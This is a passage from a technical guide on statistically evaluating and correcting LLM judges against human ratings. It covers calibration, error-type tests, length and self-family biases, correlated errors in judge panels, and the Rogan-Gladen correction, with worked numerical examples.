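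Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition, such as each model being compared, and treats 15 as the absolute minimum. In his simulations, adding a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 gave the precision of about 1.5 times as many human ratings, while a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 was hardly worth using. The formula requires a value of ρ² before rating begins, so he suggests taking it from an earlier test of a similar judge or trying a range of values.

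### Dividing ratings between good and bad outputs

For a yes/no judge, sensitivity is estimated only from outputs that people rate as good, and specificity only from those they rate as bad. Lee and colleagues propose a way to divide a fixed number of ratings between these two groups, which are defined by the human verdict rather than the judge's.

1. Collect a pilot of, for instance, 10 good and 10 bad outputs, and estimate q1 and q0 from it. Add one success and one failure to each count, so that neither estimate is exactly 1.
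2. Calculate κ = (1 − q0)/(1 − q1), the judge's error rate on bad outputs divided by its error rate on good ones.
3. If the judge accepts a share p of all outputs, give good outputs m/(1 + (1/p − 1)√κ) of the m ratings and bad outputs the rest, keeping at least the pilot number of each.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 80% of outputs, the rule assigns 140 of 200 ratings to good outputs and 60 to bad ones.

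Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 200 ratings and 1,000 test outputs, and found that the rule gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split. Their variance formula gives an interval about 11% shorter in this example if judge scores are unlimited. A random sample would do almost as well. About 83% of the outputs here are good, so it would contain about 167 good and 33 bad ones, and its interval would be 10% shorter than the equal split's. If the judge accepted only half the outputs, the random sample would do slightly better than the rule, which is an approximation for judges that are nearly always right.

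*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that finding enough good and bad outputs can take extra ratings, because nobody knows which are which until people have rated them. If one in six outputs is bad, raters would have to rate about 360 to find 60 bad ones. Searching among the outputs the judge rejected would be quicker, but the sample would contain too many of the bad outputs that the judge caught, so without weights the judge's specificity would look too high. Lee and colleagues' rule therefore suits evaluators who already have outputs of known quality, as Zhu did with the science answers he built himself. Most other evaluators would lose little by taking a random sample.

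### Intervals from small samples

Arawjo built evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations, and tested how often common 95% confidence intervals contain the true value. In one experiment, a small model sorted 120 support tickets under each of eight prompts. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared the prompts in pairs. The percentile bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and bases its interval on the spread of the results, contained the true difference in only 88% of draws. The BCa bootstrap, a more elaborate version, contained it in 82%. In wider simulations with paired yes/no data, no bootstrap interval contained the true value 95% of the time, even with 100 items.

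The package uses other intervals by default, such as the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two pass rates on the same items. When adjusted for 28 comparisons, at least one interval missed the true difference in 0.6% of draws with Bonett–Price and in about 90% with the bootstrap. However, intervals that rarely miss are wide. They were narrow enough to rule out the worst prompt in 3% of draws with 20 tickets and in 97% with 80 tickets.

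That experiment did not involve a judge, but the same problem affects corrected estimates because they depend on a labelled sample. Arawjo's corrections use prediction-powered inference, which measures the judge's error on the labelled items and allows for the uncertainty in that measurement. He tested it on 860 essays that students learning English had written on four topics and trained raters had already scored. The raters' scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The average score of six language models did show a significant difference (p = 0.0002), although those scores had "substantial" agreement with the raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). With 30 random human ratings per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 fresh draws of those ratings, it found one 5% of the time, about the false-positive rate expected of a test at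 the 5% level.

The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the scores have little noise. Perfect agreement in a small sample is also misleading. A judge that errs on 5% of outputs would still agree with raters on all 30 labelled outputs about one time in five, and the correction would then assume it makes no errors. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one where the judge's score is slightly too high and one where it is slightly too low.

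The labelled sample also has to stay separate from the data used to build the judge. If the company adjusts the judge's prompt after reading where the judge and the raters disagree, the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on other data. Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment with 350 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw the suggestions tended to adopt them, and the model scored higher when the researchers evaluated it against their labels.

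### What human ratings are supposed to measure

Even a well-drawn sample contains ratings that other people would dispute. Whether this is a problem depends on what the company wants to measure. If the company wants to know how its customers, or some other defined group, would rate its answers on average, disagreement within the group is part of what it is measuring. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) takes this view of subjective tasks, attributing disagreement to the nature of the concept rather than to annotator mistakes. One rating per answer, from a randomly chosen member of the group, then gives an unbiased estimate of that average.

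For that purpose, it is usually better to rate more answers than to rate each answer more often. If differences between raters account for 0.4 of the company's variance of 1.17, rating 200 answers once each gives a standard error of 0.076, while rating 100 answers twice each gives 0.098. Rating a random subset twice is still worthwhile because it shows how much raters differ.

The quantity being estimated depends on how the ratings are combined. If six in ten people would approve of each answer, the average approval rate is 60%. A majority of three raters would approve of 65% of the answers, and a majority of a very large panel would approve of all of them.

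The company may instead care about an underlying quality T that raters can miss, such as whether an answer is factually correct. The human ratings H then contain errors too. If those errors average zero, H and T still have the same average. Errors in yes/no ratings rarely average zero, because mistakes on good answers and mistakes on bad answers cancel only by coincidence.

### Correcting for known human error rates

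*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* includes a correction for yes/no ratings with known error rates. Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct, h1 the share of correct answers that raters accept, and h0 the share of incorrect answers that they reject. Raters then accept a share

r = h1θ + (1 − h0)(1 − θ), so that θ = (r + h0 − 1)/(h1 + h0 − 1).

If 90% of answers are correct and raters judge both correct and incorrect answers with 90% accuracy, they accept 82% of answers. The formula recovers the 90% but increases the standard error by a quarter.

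Rater errors distort the judge's measured error rates even more. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 against the truth. Half of the answers that raters reject are correct, and the judge rightly accepts most of them, so its specificity measured against the raters is only 0.43.

The paper corrects this by assuming that, once the truth about an answer is known, the judge's verdict and the rater's are independent. Then

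Pr(judge yes, rater yes) = h1 × q1θ + (1 − h0) × (1 − q0)(1 − θ),

Pr(judge yes, rater no) = (1 − h1) × q1θ + h0 × (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

The company observes both probabilities on the left and knows h1 and h0, so it can solve for q1θ and (1 − q0)(1 − θ). From these it can find q1 and q0. In the example, this recovers a specificity of 0.80.

The independence assumption is hard to believe for language models, because a confident, fluent fabrication is likely to fool both the judge and a hurried rater. If the judge accepted every incorrect answer that fooled the raters, with all the error rates unchanged, the correction would put the judge's specificity at 0.90, which is too high because the judge and the raters make the same mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) allows for shared errors in its simulations by giving the language model some probability of copying the human label.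 Duan and Pelger call biases that a model shares with its reference labels the uncorrectable case.

The correction also requires estimates of h1 and h0, which can be obtained, for example, by having experts settle a set of difficult answers. Errors in those estimates carry through to the result, and additional ordinary ratings can't remove them. If the raters' error rates are unknown, one rating per answer generally isn't enough to recover θ.

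Several ratings can be enough under further assumptions. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) uses two or more human coders to recover the average of the unobserved true label, and requires coders to be right more than half the time. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels without any trusted ones. In its simulation with advertisements, the labels' errors were independent given the true class and the other variables. But the three best labels all came from GPT-4 with different prompts, and such labels would probably share mistakes in practice.

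### When correcting towards human ratings makes things worse

Rater noise that is unrelated to T is classical error, so it shrinks the slope when the rating is a covariate. Suppose T has variance 1, the true slope of an outcome Y on T is 1, and human ratings equal T plus unrelated noise with variance 0.67. The ratings then have a reliability of 0.6, and regressing Y on them gives a slope of 0.6. If the judge's scores also equal T plus unrelated noise but have a reliability of 0.8, regressing Y on the raw scores gives a slope of 0.8. Correcting this estimate to match the slope from human ratings would move it from 0.8 to 0.6, further from the true slope of 1.

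*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines television ads, where two people often disagree on whether an ad is "narrative", and argues that more human labels only estimate the wrong slope more precisely. Using 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 ads, the study found that uncorrected language-model labels sometimes gave slopes closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than human labels did, particularly for the features on which raters disagreed most.

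This doesn't justify leaving judge scores uncorrected. In an earlier version of the paper, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance* (2025), Overgoor, Knight and Bart found that off-the-shelf models could produce significant effects opposite in direction to those in human-labelled data. The later version adds that standard validation measures rarely reveal the cases where the uncorrected labels do better.

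Its remedy is a second independent rater, whose ratings serve as an instrumental variable: a variable related to the true quality but not to the first rater's mistakes or to anything else that affects the outcome. If H₁ and H₂ are the two ratings, the estimate is

Cov(H₂,Y)/Cov(H₂,H₁) = βVar(T)/Var(T) = β.

Each rater's noise drops out because it is unrelated to the other rater's noise and to Y. In the example, the estimated slope is 1, the true value. If the raters' errors had a covariance of 0.2 because both misread the same ads in the same way, the estimate would be 1/1.2, or 0.83. The second ratings must cover items whose outcome is known, and less reliable raters have to rate more items.

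Calibration can also avoid targeting the human-rating slope here. If rater noise is unrelated to the judge score, it averages out at each score, so E[H|S] equals E[T|S]. A regression on the calibrated score then gives a slope of 0.8/0.8 = 1, even though the calibration used noisy ratings. This requires the judge's errors to be unrelated both to the raters' errors and to everything else that affects Y. A correction aimed at the human-rating slope needs neither condition, but it would give 0.6.

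## Testing what kind of error a judge makes

The labelled sample can also show what kind of error the judge makes. This takes four regressions, which ordinary statistical software can run.

| Test | Regression | What a pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Berkson test | H on S | Intercept 0, slope 1, no curvature |
| Classical test | S on H | Intercept 0, slope 1, no curvature |
| Covariate test | H on S and Z | No effect of Z |
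| Outcome test | Y on H, S and Z | No effect of S |

### The Berkson test

Under Berkson error, answers with a given score have that score as their average human rating. Fitting the line

H = a + bS + remainder

should therefore give a = 0 and b = 1, and adding S² should not improve the fit. It is convenient to regress H − S on S instead, because then every coefficient should be zero and the software's usual significance tests apply directly.

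The company's raw scores give a = 0.88 and b = 0.63, with a 95% interval for the slope of 0.52 to 0.73, so they clearly fail the test. They show no curvature, since all five average ratings lie within about 0.1 of the line.

The slope equals the correlation between H and S multiplied by SD(H)/SD(S), where SD is the standard deviation. A slope below 1 means that a one-point difference in score goes with less than a one-point difference in average rating. Noise in the scores lowers the slope, and squeezing the scores towards the middle raises it. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fits the same line but wrongly takes a slope far below 1 as a sign that the judge squeezes its scores.

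The average of H − S measures a judge's leniency better than the intercept does, because the intercept is the predicted rating for a score of 0, which isn't on the scale. Morandi also takes a positive intercept to mean that the judge underrates. The company's intercept is positive, but its average H − S is −0.51 (interval −0.64 to −0.38), so its judge overrates on average.

A straight-line calibration can also leave errors when the relation between the judge's scores and the reference scores is curved. Morandi simulated this case, using reference scores from GPT-4 rather than from people. The straight-line calibration left errors of up to about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 5, however many labels it used. A flexible neural model had a smaller average error than the straight line with 1,500 labels (0.320 against 0.359), but with 100 labels it did no better.

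A judge that fails the Berkson test can still be useful, because calibration corrects the intercept, the slope and any curve. But a calibrated score always passes the test on the labels used to calibrate it, even if the judge is poor, so the company needs to test it on other labels. It could split its 200 answers into five parts, calibrate on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

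### The classical test, and why no imperfect judge passes both

Under classical error, answers with a given human rating have that rating as their average score. The line is now

S = c + dH + noise,

and a pass requires c = 0 and d = 1. The company's scores give c = 1.64 and d = 0.65, with an interval for the slope of 0.54 to 0.76, so they fail this test too. An answer that people rate one point higher gets a score only 0.65 higher on average.

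Besides the judge, noise in the human ratings and the limits of the rating scale can cause a failure. The noise flattens this slope, so even a judge with purely classical error around the true quality would get a slope of 0.6 if the ratings had a reliability of 0.6. Rater noise that is unrelated to the judge's score does not bias the Berkson test. A judge cannot overrate an answer that people rate 5, so its errors on those answers average zero only if it never underrates them either.

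No imperfect judge can pass both tests. The two slopes are

b = Cov(H,S)/Var(S) and d = Cov(H,S)/Var(H),

and their product is

b × d = Cov(H,S)²/(Var(S) Var(H)) = ρ²,

the squared correlation between scores and ratings. If both slopes were 1, the correlation would have to be perfect. A judge with Berkson error must have a classical slope of ρ², and a judge with classical error must have a Berkson slope of ρ². Nothing prevents a judge from failing both, as the company's does (0.63 × 0.65 = 0.41).

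### The covariate test

A judge can pass the Berkson test overall and still be wrong about particular groups of answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. If a model's error averages +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in the other, its average error overall is zero, but its estimate of the difference between the groups is wrong by δ.

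The covariate test adds features such as length, topic and the model that wrote the answer:

H = a + bS + cZ + remainder.

The judge passes this test if c and the coefficient on S × Z are both close to zero. The second coefficient measures how much the slope differs between groups. If Z has any effect, the calibration depends on Z and should include it. For example, the company's judge fails if, among answers it scores 4, people give the long ones an average of 3.1 and the short ones 3.7.

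A failure doesn't show that the judge favours one group. Suppose people rate billing answers 3.6 on average and technical answers 2.8, and the judge adds the same unrelated noise to both. If 64% of the variance in scores within each topic comes from the human ratings, the expected rating of an answer is

topic average + 0.64 × (score − topic average).

Billing answers then have an expected rating 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.29 higher than technical answers with the same score, even though the judge treats both topics alike. This is because a high score on a technical answer is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

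To test whether the judge treats topics differently, the company should regress S on H and Z. This regression compares the judge's scores for answers that people rated equally. Calibration has to predict H from S, so it needs the covariate test instead. Studies of judge bias often use something closer to the regression of S on H and Z, so a finding that a judge is unbiased about length does not show that a calibration can leave length out.

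### The outcome test

If the company knows an outcome for the rated answers, it can check directly whether the error is nondifferential by fitting

Y = α + βH + δS + γZ + ε.

A pass means that δ is close to zero. If it isn't, the error is differential.

Suppose Y is the number of minutes a customer later spends on the phone, each extra rating point saves 2 minutes (β = −2), and each extra score point saves another minute among equally rated answers (δ = −1), perhaps because the judge rewards a confident tone that also reassures customers. The slope on the calibrated score is then about

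β + δ/0.63 = −2 − 1.6 = −3.6,

which overstates the effect of helpfulness by 80%. Calibrating the scores makes this part of the bias larger than δ because it compresses them.

Rater noise can also make δ nonzero. If the ratings are noisy measures of the quality that affects Y, the judge score can add information about that quality even when the judge's own error is nondifferential. A second rating of the same answers helps separate the explanations. If rater noise is the cause, δ should shrink when the average of two ratings replaces a single one.

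### What 200 labels can and cannot detect

With 200 labels, a pass may only mean that the test was too weak to detect a departure. The table gives the smallest departures that the company would detect four times in five at the 5% significance level. These figures use the company's variances and assume that the covariates are unrelated to the score. If they are related, a departure would have to be larger to be detected as often.

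| Departure | Smallest size reliably detected |
|---|---|
| Average of H − S differs from 0 | 0.18 points |
| Slope of H on S differs from 1 | 0.15 |
| Average rating at a score of 3 is off the line between the averages at 1 and 5 | 0.47 points |
| Long and short answers with the same score differ in rating (half are long) | 0.33 points |
| One topic differs from the rest at the same score (a tenth of answers) | 0.55 points |
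| Slope differs between long and short answers | 0.30 |
| Two of four models differ at the same score (50 answers each) | 0.47 points |
| S is related to Y once H is known | Partial correlation of 0.20 |

So 200 labels are plenty for finding general leniency or a badly wrong slope, but they can miss differences between groups that would matter in a comparison. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between long and short answers would take about 2,200 labels. If the company wants to compare topics, it should include topic in the calibration even if the covariate test finds no effect. It should also choose its covariates in advance, because ten separate tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

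In practice, the outcome test is the weakest of the four. If phone times vary by 5 minutes around their expected value, the company would detect the effect of −1 minute in the example only about two times in three, even though that effect inflates the estimate by 80%.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, give a real case from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. It agreed with human labels on 92% of 448,000 comments. But it misclassified comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, and the correlation between its errors and disclosure was 0.121. In a regression with disclosure as the outcome and toxicity as a covariate, that error is differential. A sample of 200 labels would detect a correlation this small only about 40% of the time.

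The bias can still be large. TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated a classifier with 74% accuracy whose predictions had a correlation of −0.17 with the part of the outcome that the true covariates didn't explain. Regressing on its raw predictions gave a slope with the wrong sign. An evaluator with 200 labels should check whether the conclusion would hold at both ends of the confidence interval for δ.

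### Converting yes/no verdicts

When verdicts are coded as 1 and 0, the regressions reduce to a few proportions. In the Berkson test, the intercept is the share of rejected outputs that are good, and the slope is the share of accepted outputs that are good, minus the intercept. Only a perfect judge has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

In the classical test, the intercept is 1 − q0, the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts, and the slope is

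q1 − (1 − q0) = q1 + q0 − 1,

which is Youden's J. Again only a perfect judge can pass.

Calibration converts each verdict into the probability that the output is good. Suppose 60% of outputs are good, q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. The judge accepts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all outputs correctly and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 wrongly, so

"yes" becomes 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 0.818,

"no" becomes 0.06/(0.06 + 0.28) = 0.176.

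The raw verdicts give 66% as the share of good outputs. The converted verdicts average 0.66 × 0.818 + 0.34 × 0.176 = 0.60, which is the correct share. With a labelled random sample, the company can convert the verdicts without q1 and q0 by calculating the share of good outputs among those the judge accepted and among those it rejected.

The remainder U now averages zero after either verdict, but its distribution still depends on the verdict. After a "yes", U is +0.182 for a good output and −0.818 for a bad one, while after a "no" it is +0.824 for a good output and −0.176 for a bad one.

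The conversion also creates Berkson error only in the population where the company fitted it. Suppose a weaker assistant gives good answers only 30% of the time, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The judge accepts 48% of these answers. Using the old values of 0.818 for accepted answers and 0.176 for rejected ones gives an average of 0.48, far above the true 0.30. The correct values would be 0.563 and 0.058, so a "yes" is now much weaker evidence that an answer is good.

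### Leniency and spread in real judges

Real judges often make one kind of mistake far more than the other. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. These rates give an intercept of 0.104 and a slope of 0.895, so it fails the classical test. The study covers 1,800 verdicts on 180 answers, but the errors cluster by question, so the 95% interval for the 10.4% runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the covariate test should include the checklist line.

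These problems would be undetectable without reference labels. Zhu also calculated KR-20, a common measure of whether the items in a test give consistent results. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the reference labels, so it could not distinguish this judge from one that makes no errors.

The direction of the average error, which appears in the Berkson test, depends on the judge and the task. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that all nine models judged comments hateful more readily than the median human rater did. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models scored outputs higher than people did, and their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340.

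Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the opposite more often in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which compared judges with human labels on seven sets of graded ratings. On six of them, three language models and a classifier called Jev all gave lower ratings than people on average. For essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of ratings in the top two levels, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest, as an exploratory explanation, that the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. A second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, did not show the same shortfall.

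A judge's average error can be close to zero even when its scores are squeezed towards the middle of the scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Kimi K2.6 had an average error of −0.01 but squeezed its scores towards the middle like the other models.

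These essay scores fail the classical test by a wide margin, but they come closer to passing the Berkson test. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores, and the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.53. The Berkson slope is therefore roughly 0.53/0.62, or 0.85, and the classical slope roughly 0.53 × 0.62, or 0.33. (These figures are approximate, because they combine medians across models and use a rank correlation.)

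TeBlunthuis and colleagues leave Berkson error out of their analysis because they find it hard to imagine in an automated classifier, whose predictions would have to vary less than its training data. The essay judges' scores do vary less than the human scores. But lower variance is necessary for Berkson error, not sufficient, and these scores fail the covariate test badly.

Not all judges compress their scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and a human rater both preferred cleaned-up code to raw decompiler output, but the gap in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large as the gap in the human's. If the human rating is the target, the judge's scores would have a Berkson slope well below 1. The comparison used one rater and 20 pairs, so it mainly shows that a judge can rank outputs well and still misstate the size of a difference.

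### Which items are hard to judge

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open-weight language models with eight human raters on 1,600 summaries of news articles. It estimated the quality of each summary with a statistical model that allows for how strict each rater is. The correlation between the estimates from people and from the language models was 0.372.

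The product of the Berkson and classical slopes for these estimates is therefore 0.372², or 0.14. If the models' estimates passed the Berkson test, their classical slope would be only 0.14. Noise in the estimates explains little of the low correlation, because adjusting for the reliabilities that Cong and colleagues report (0.859 for people and 0.948 for the models) raises it only from 0.372 to about 0.41.

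The choice of raters and models matters more. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some were very small. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.688.

They then measured how far individual ratings strayed from the fitted model's predictions, and called a large deviation "residual hardness". People and language models differed on which items were hard, with a correlation of only 0.145 across 6,400 combinations of a summary and a quality dimension. The language models had the most trouble with factual consistency, where 74.7% of items counted as hard for them and 50.8% for people. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. The mismatch remained when the comparison was restricted to experts and larger models.

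A judge's scores could be right on average for both coherence and consistency but much less reliable for one of them. The covariate test, which regresses H on S and Z, would not show this because it tests the average of the errors rather than their spread. To test the spread, the company can square the residuals from that regression and regress the squares on S and Z. If S or Z has an effect, U does not have the same distribution for all items, which rules out corrections that assume it does.

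### Length

The essay study gives the clearest example of a failed covariate test. Essay length still had a correlation of 0.64 with the human score after controlling for the median model's score. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low.

The models seem to give similar scores to long and short essays that people rate equally, rather than penalising length. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length. If the models' scores depended on length only through the quality that people saw, their correlation with length would be about 0.73 × 0.53, or 0.39. Their median correlation was 0.42. The covariate test therefore seems to fail for the same reason as in the billing example.

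The calibration still has to include length. With 100 human-scored essays, a calibration based on the average score of the three best models agreed with human scores at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.621, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding length raised the kappa to 0.758. Rangel and Davalos warn that including length partly copies the raters' own reliance on it. Copying it is appropriate if the company wants to predict human ratings, but not if it thinks the raters reward length too much.

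Other studies test whether judges favour length for its own sake, and the results vary by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality by padding answers with filler. Three judges tended to prefer the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias of about 0.01 or less for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. It concluded that the problem had shrunk over two generations of models, at least under the single rubric it used.

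How closely a judge's ratings follow response length probably depends a great deal on the rubric. When *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked judges to rate how verbose responses were, their ratings correlated at 0.87 with actual length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. An evaluator can't assume that a judge with no length bias on one question will have none on another.

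### A judge's own outputs and those of related models

Judges may also favour text from their own model family, which is hard to measure because some families write better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, for a total of 9,312 judgments. The obvious measure of bias, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly tracked the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi had none.

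Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The same-family advantage ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. On a subset with agreed human verdicts, controlling for those verdicts left the advantage almost unchanged. This analysis regresses S on H and Z, and it shows that these judges rate equally good answers differently depending on which model wrote them.

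Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and controlling for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

A study without any model-written text suggests the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate their own and one another's choices on a 7-point scale. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. The preference was only 0.003 points, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06, after the study controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But the study had no human ratings, so it could not detect a bias that all the judges shared.

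Judges gave about 0.4 points more to choices labelled as their own than to choices labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Evaluators should hide the author's identity from the judge but still include the author in the covariate test.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, run this form of the covariate test. They calibrate a judge on one model's answers and then check whether the remaining error averages zero for each other model. With GPT-5's ratings in place of human ones, the calibration passed for three models and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose calibrated scores were too high.

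Answer order is another covariate worth testing in pairwise comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges named a different winner 55.4% of the time. Independent random errors of equal size in each direction could not push this rate above 50%, so position must have influenced some of the verdicts. Averaging the verdicts from both orders cancels a pure preference for one position, but pairs whose winner changes become ties and provide no information about which answer is better.

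### Panels of judges

Using several judges would help if they made different mistakes. When k judges have errors of equal variance and each pair of errors has a correlation of φ, their average is as precise as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

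9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Item difficulty explained little of this. Kohli estimated that if the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would be about 94% accurate, even with their higher error rates on items that people disagreed about. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as its best judge's 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time.

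Judges with different designs can also make the same errors. The classifiers that Rao and Callison-Burch tested return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and, unlike the language models, write no explanation. On the 84 graded ratings where the classifier Jev was most confidently wrong, three language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors. Some of the overlap may reflect disputed labels, because human raters had disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings.

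Because judges share errors, neither another judge's scores nor a panel's consensus can replace H in these tests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets of graded ratings. A judge could pass the Berkson test against such a panel but fail it against human ratings.

A panel can still supply a better score than one judge, and the company can calibrate and test the panel's average like any other score. But averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share. Shared errors stay in the average and are still related to length, topic or the author.

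### Repeated verdicts from one judge

Asking the same judge several times is cheaper than using a panel, and the answers vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from each judge and found that at least one in five of those ratings differed from the judge's most common rating. This part of the judge's error behaves like random noise, so averaging the ratings reduces it.

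Most of the error remains even with repeated verdicts from the same judge. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models on whether an answer matched a reference answer, with ten verdicts per item under each of three prompts. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, calculated among items with the same true label, ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the same formula as for panels, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the judge with the most varied verdicts under the standard prompt, collecting twenty verdicts instead of ten would raise that number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

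Ignoring this correlation gives badly misleading results. Some methods try to estimate a judge's error rates from repeated verdicts alone, by treating disagreement among them as a sign of error. A judge that repeats the same mistake ten times then looks accurate. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard version, which assumes the verdicts are independent, on 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers the judge accepted never contained the value calculated from human labels. A version that allows for the correlation did much better when the judge had a high Youden's J, but it failed when J was close to zero or negative.

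The same mistake can occur in the four tests. If the company enters ten verdicts on each answer as separate rows, the regressions will count 200 rated answers as 2,000, and their standard errors will be too small. The company should average the verdicts first and use one row per answer.

The company also has to calibrate the score it will actually use. Averaging runs removes some noise, which usually makes the slope of human ratings (H) on scores (S) steeper. If the company plans to average three runs for each unlabelled answer, it needs to average three for each labelled answer as well.

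## Correcting an average score or a win rate

At its simplest, the company wants to know what share of its assistant's answers people would call good. It may also want to know how often people would prefer them to a rival's answers, which is a win rate. Both are averages of a yes/no human rating H, which is 1 for a good or preferred answer and 0 otherwise, so the same corrections work for both. We write θ for the true average.

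Take the yes/no judge used earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and suppose people would call 60% of the answers good. The company now has 2,000 unrated answers and another 200 that raters have labelled, all drawn at random from the same source. If the counts come out exactly as expected, they are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 108 | 12 | 120 |
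| Rated bad | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Unrated | 1,320 | 680 | 2,000 |

The naive estimate is 1,320/2,000, or 0.66. Its standard error is 0.011, so its 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.68 and excludes the true value of 0.60. The 200 human ratings alone give 0.60 with a standard error of 0.035. A correction that uses the judge is useful only if its standard error is smaller than 0.035.

### Undoing the judge's error rates

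The oldest correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It has the same form as the earlier correction for raters with known error rates, with the judge in the rater's place. If the judge accepts a share p of the outputs, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. The company takes p from the unrated answers and the error rates from the rated ones, and gets (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60.

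Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for automated judges. With m1 good and m0 bad outputs in the labelled sample, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1]/J².

For the company this gives a standard error of 0.047, so it would do better to ignore the judge and average the 200 ratings.

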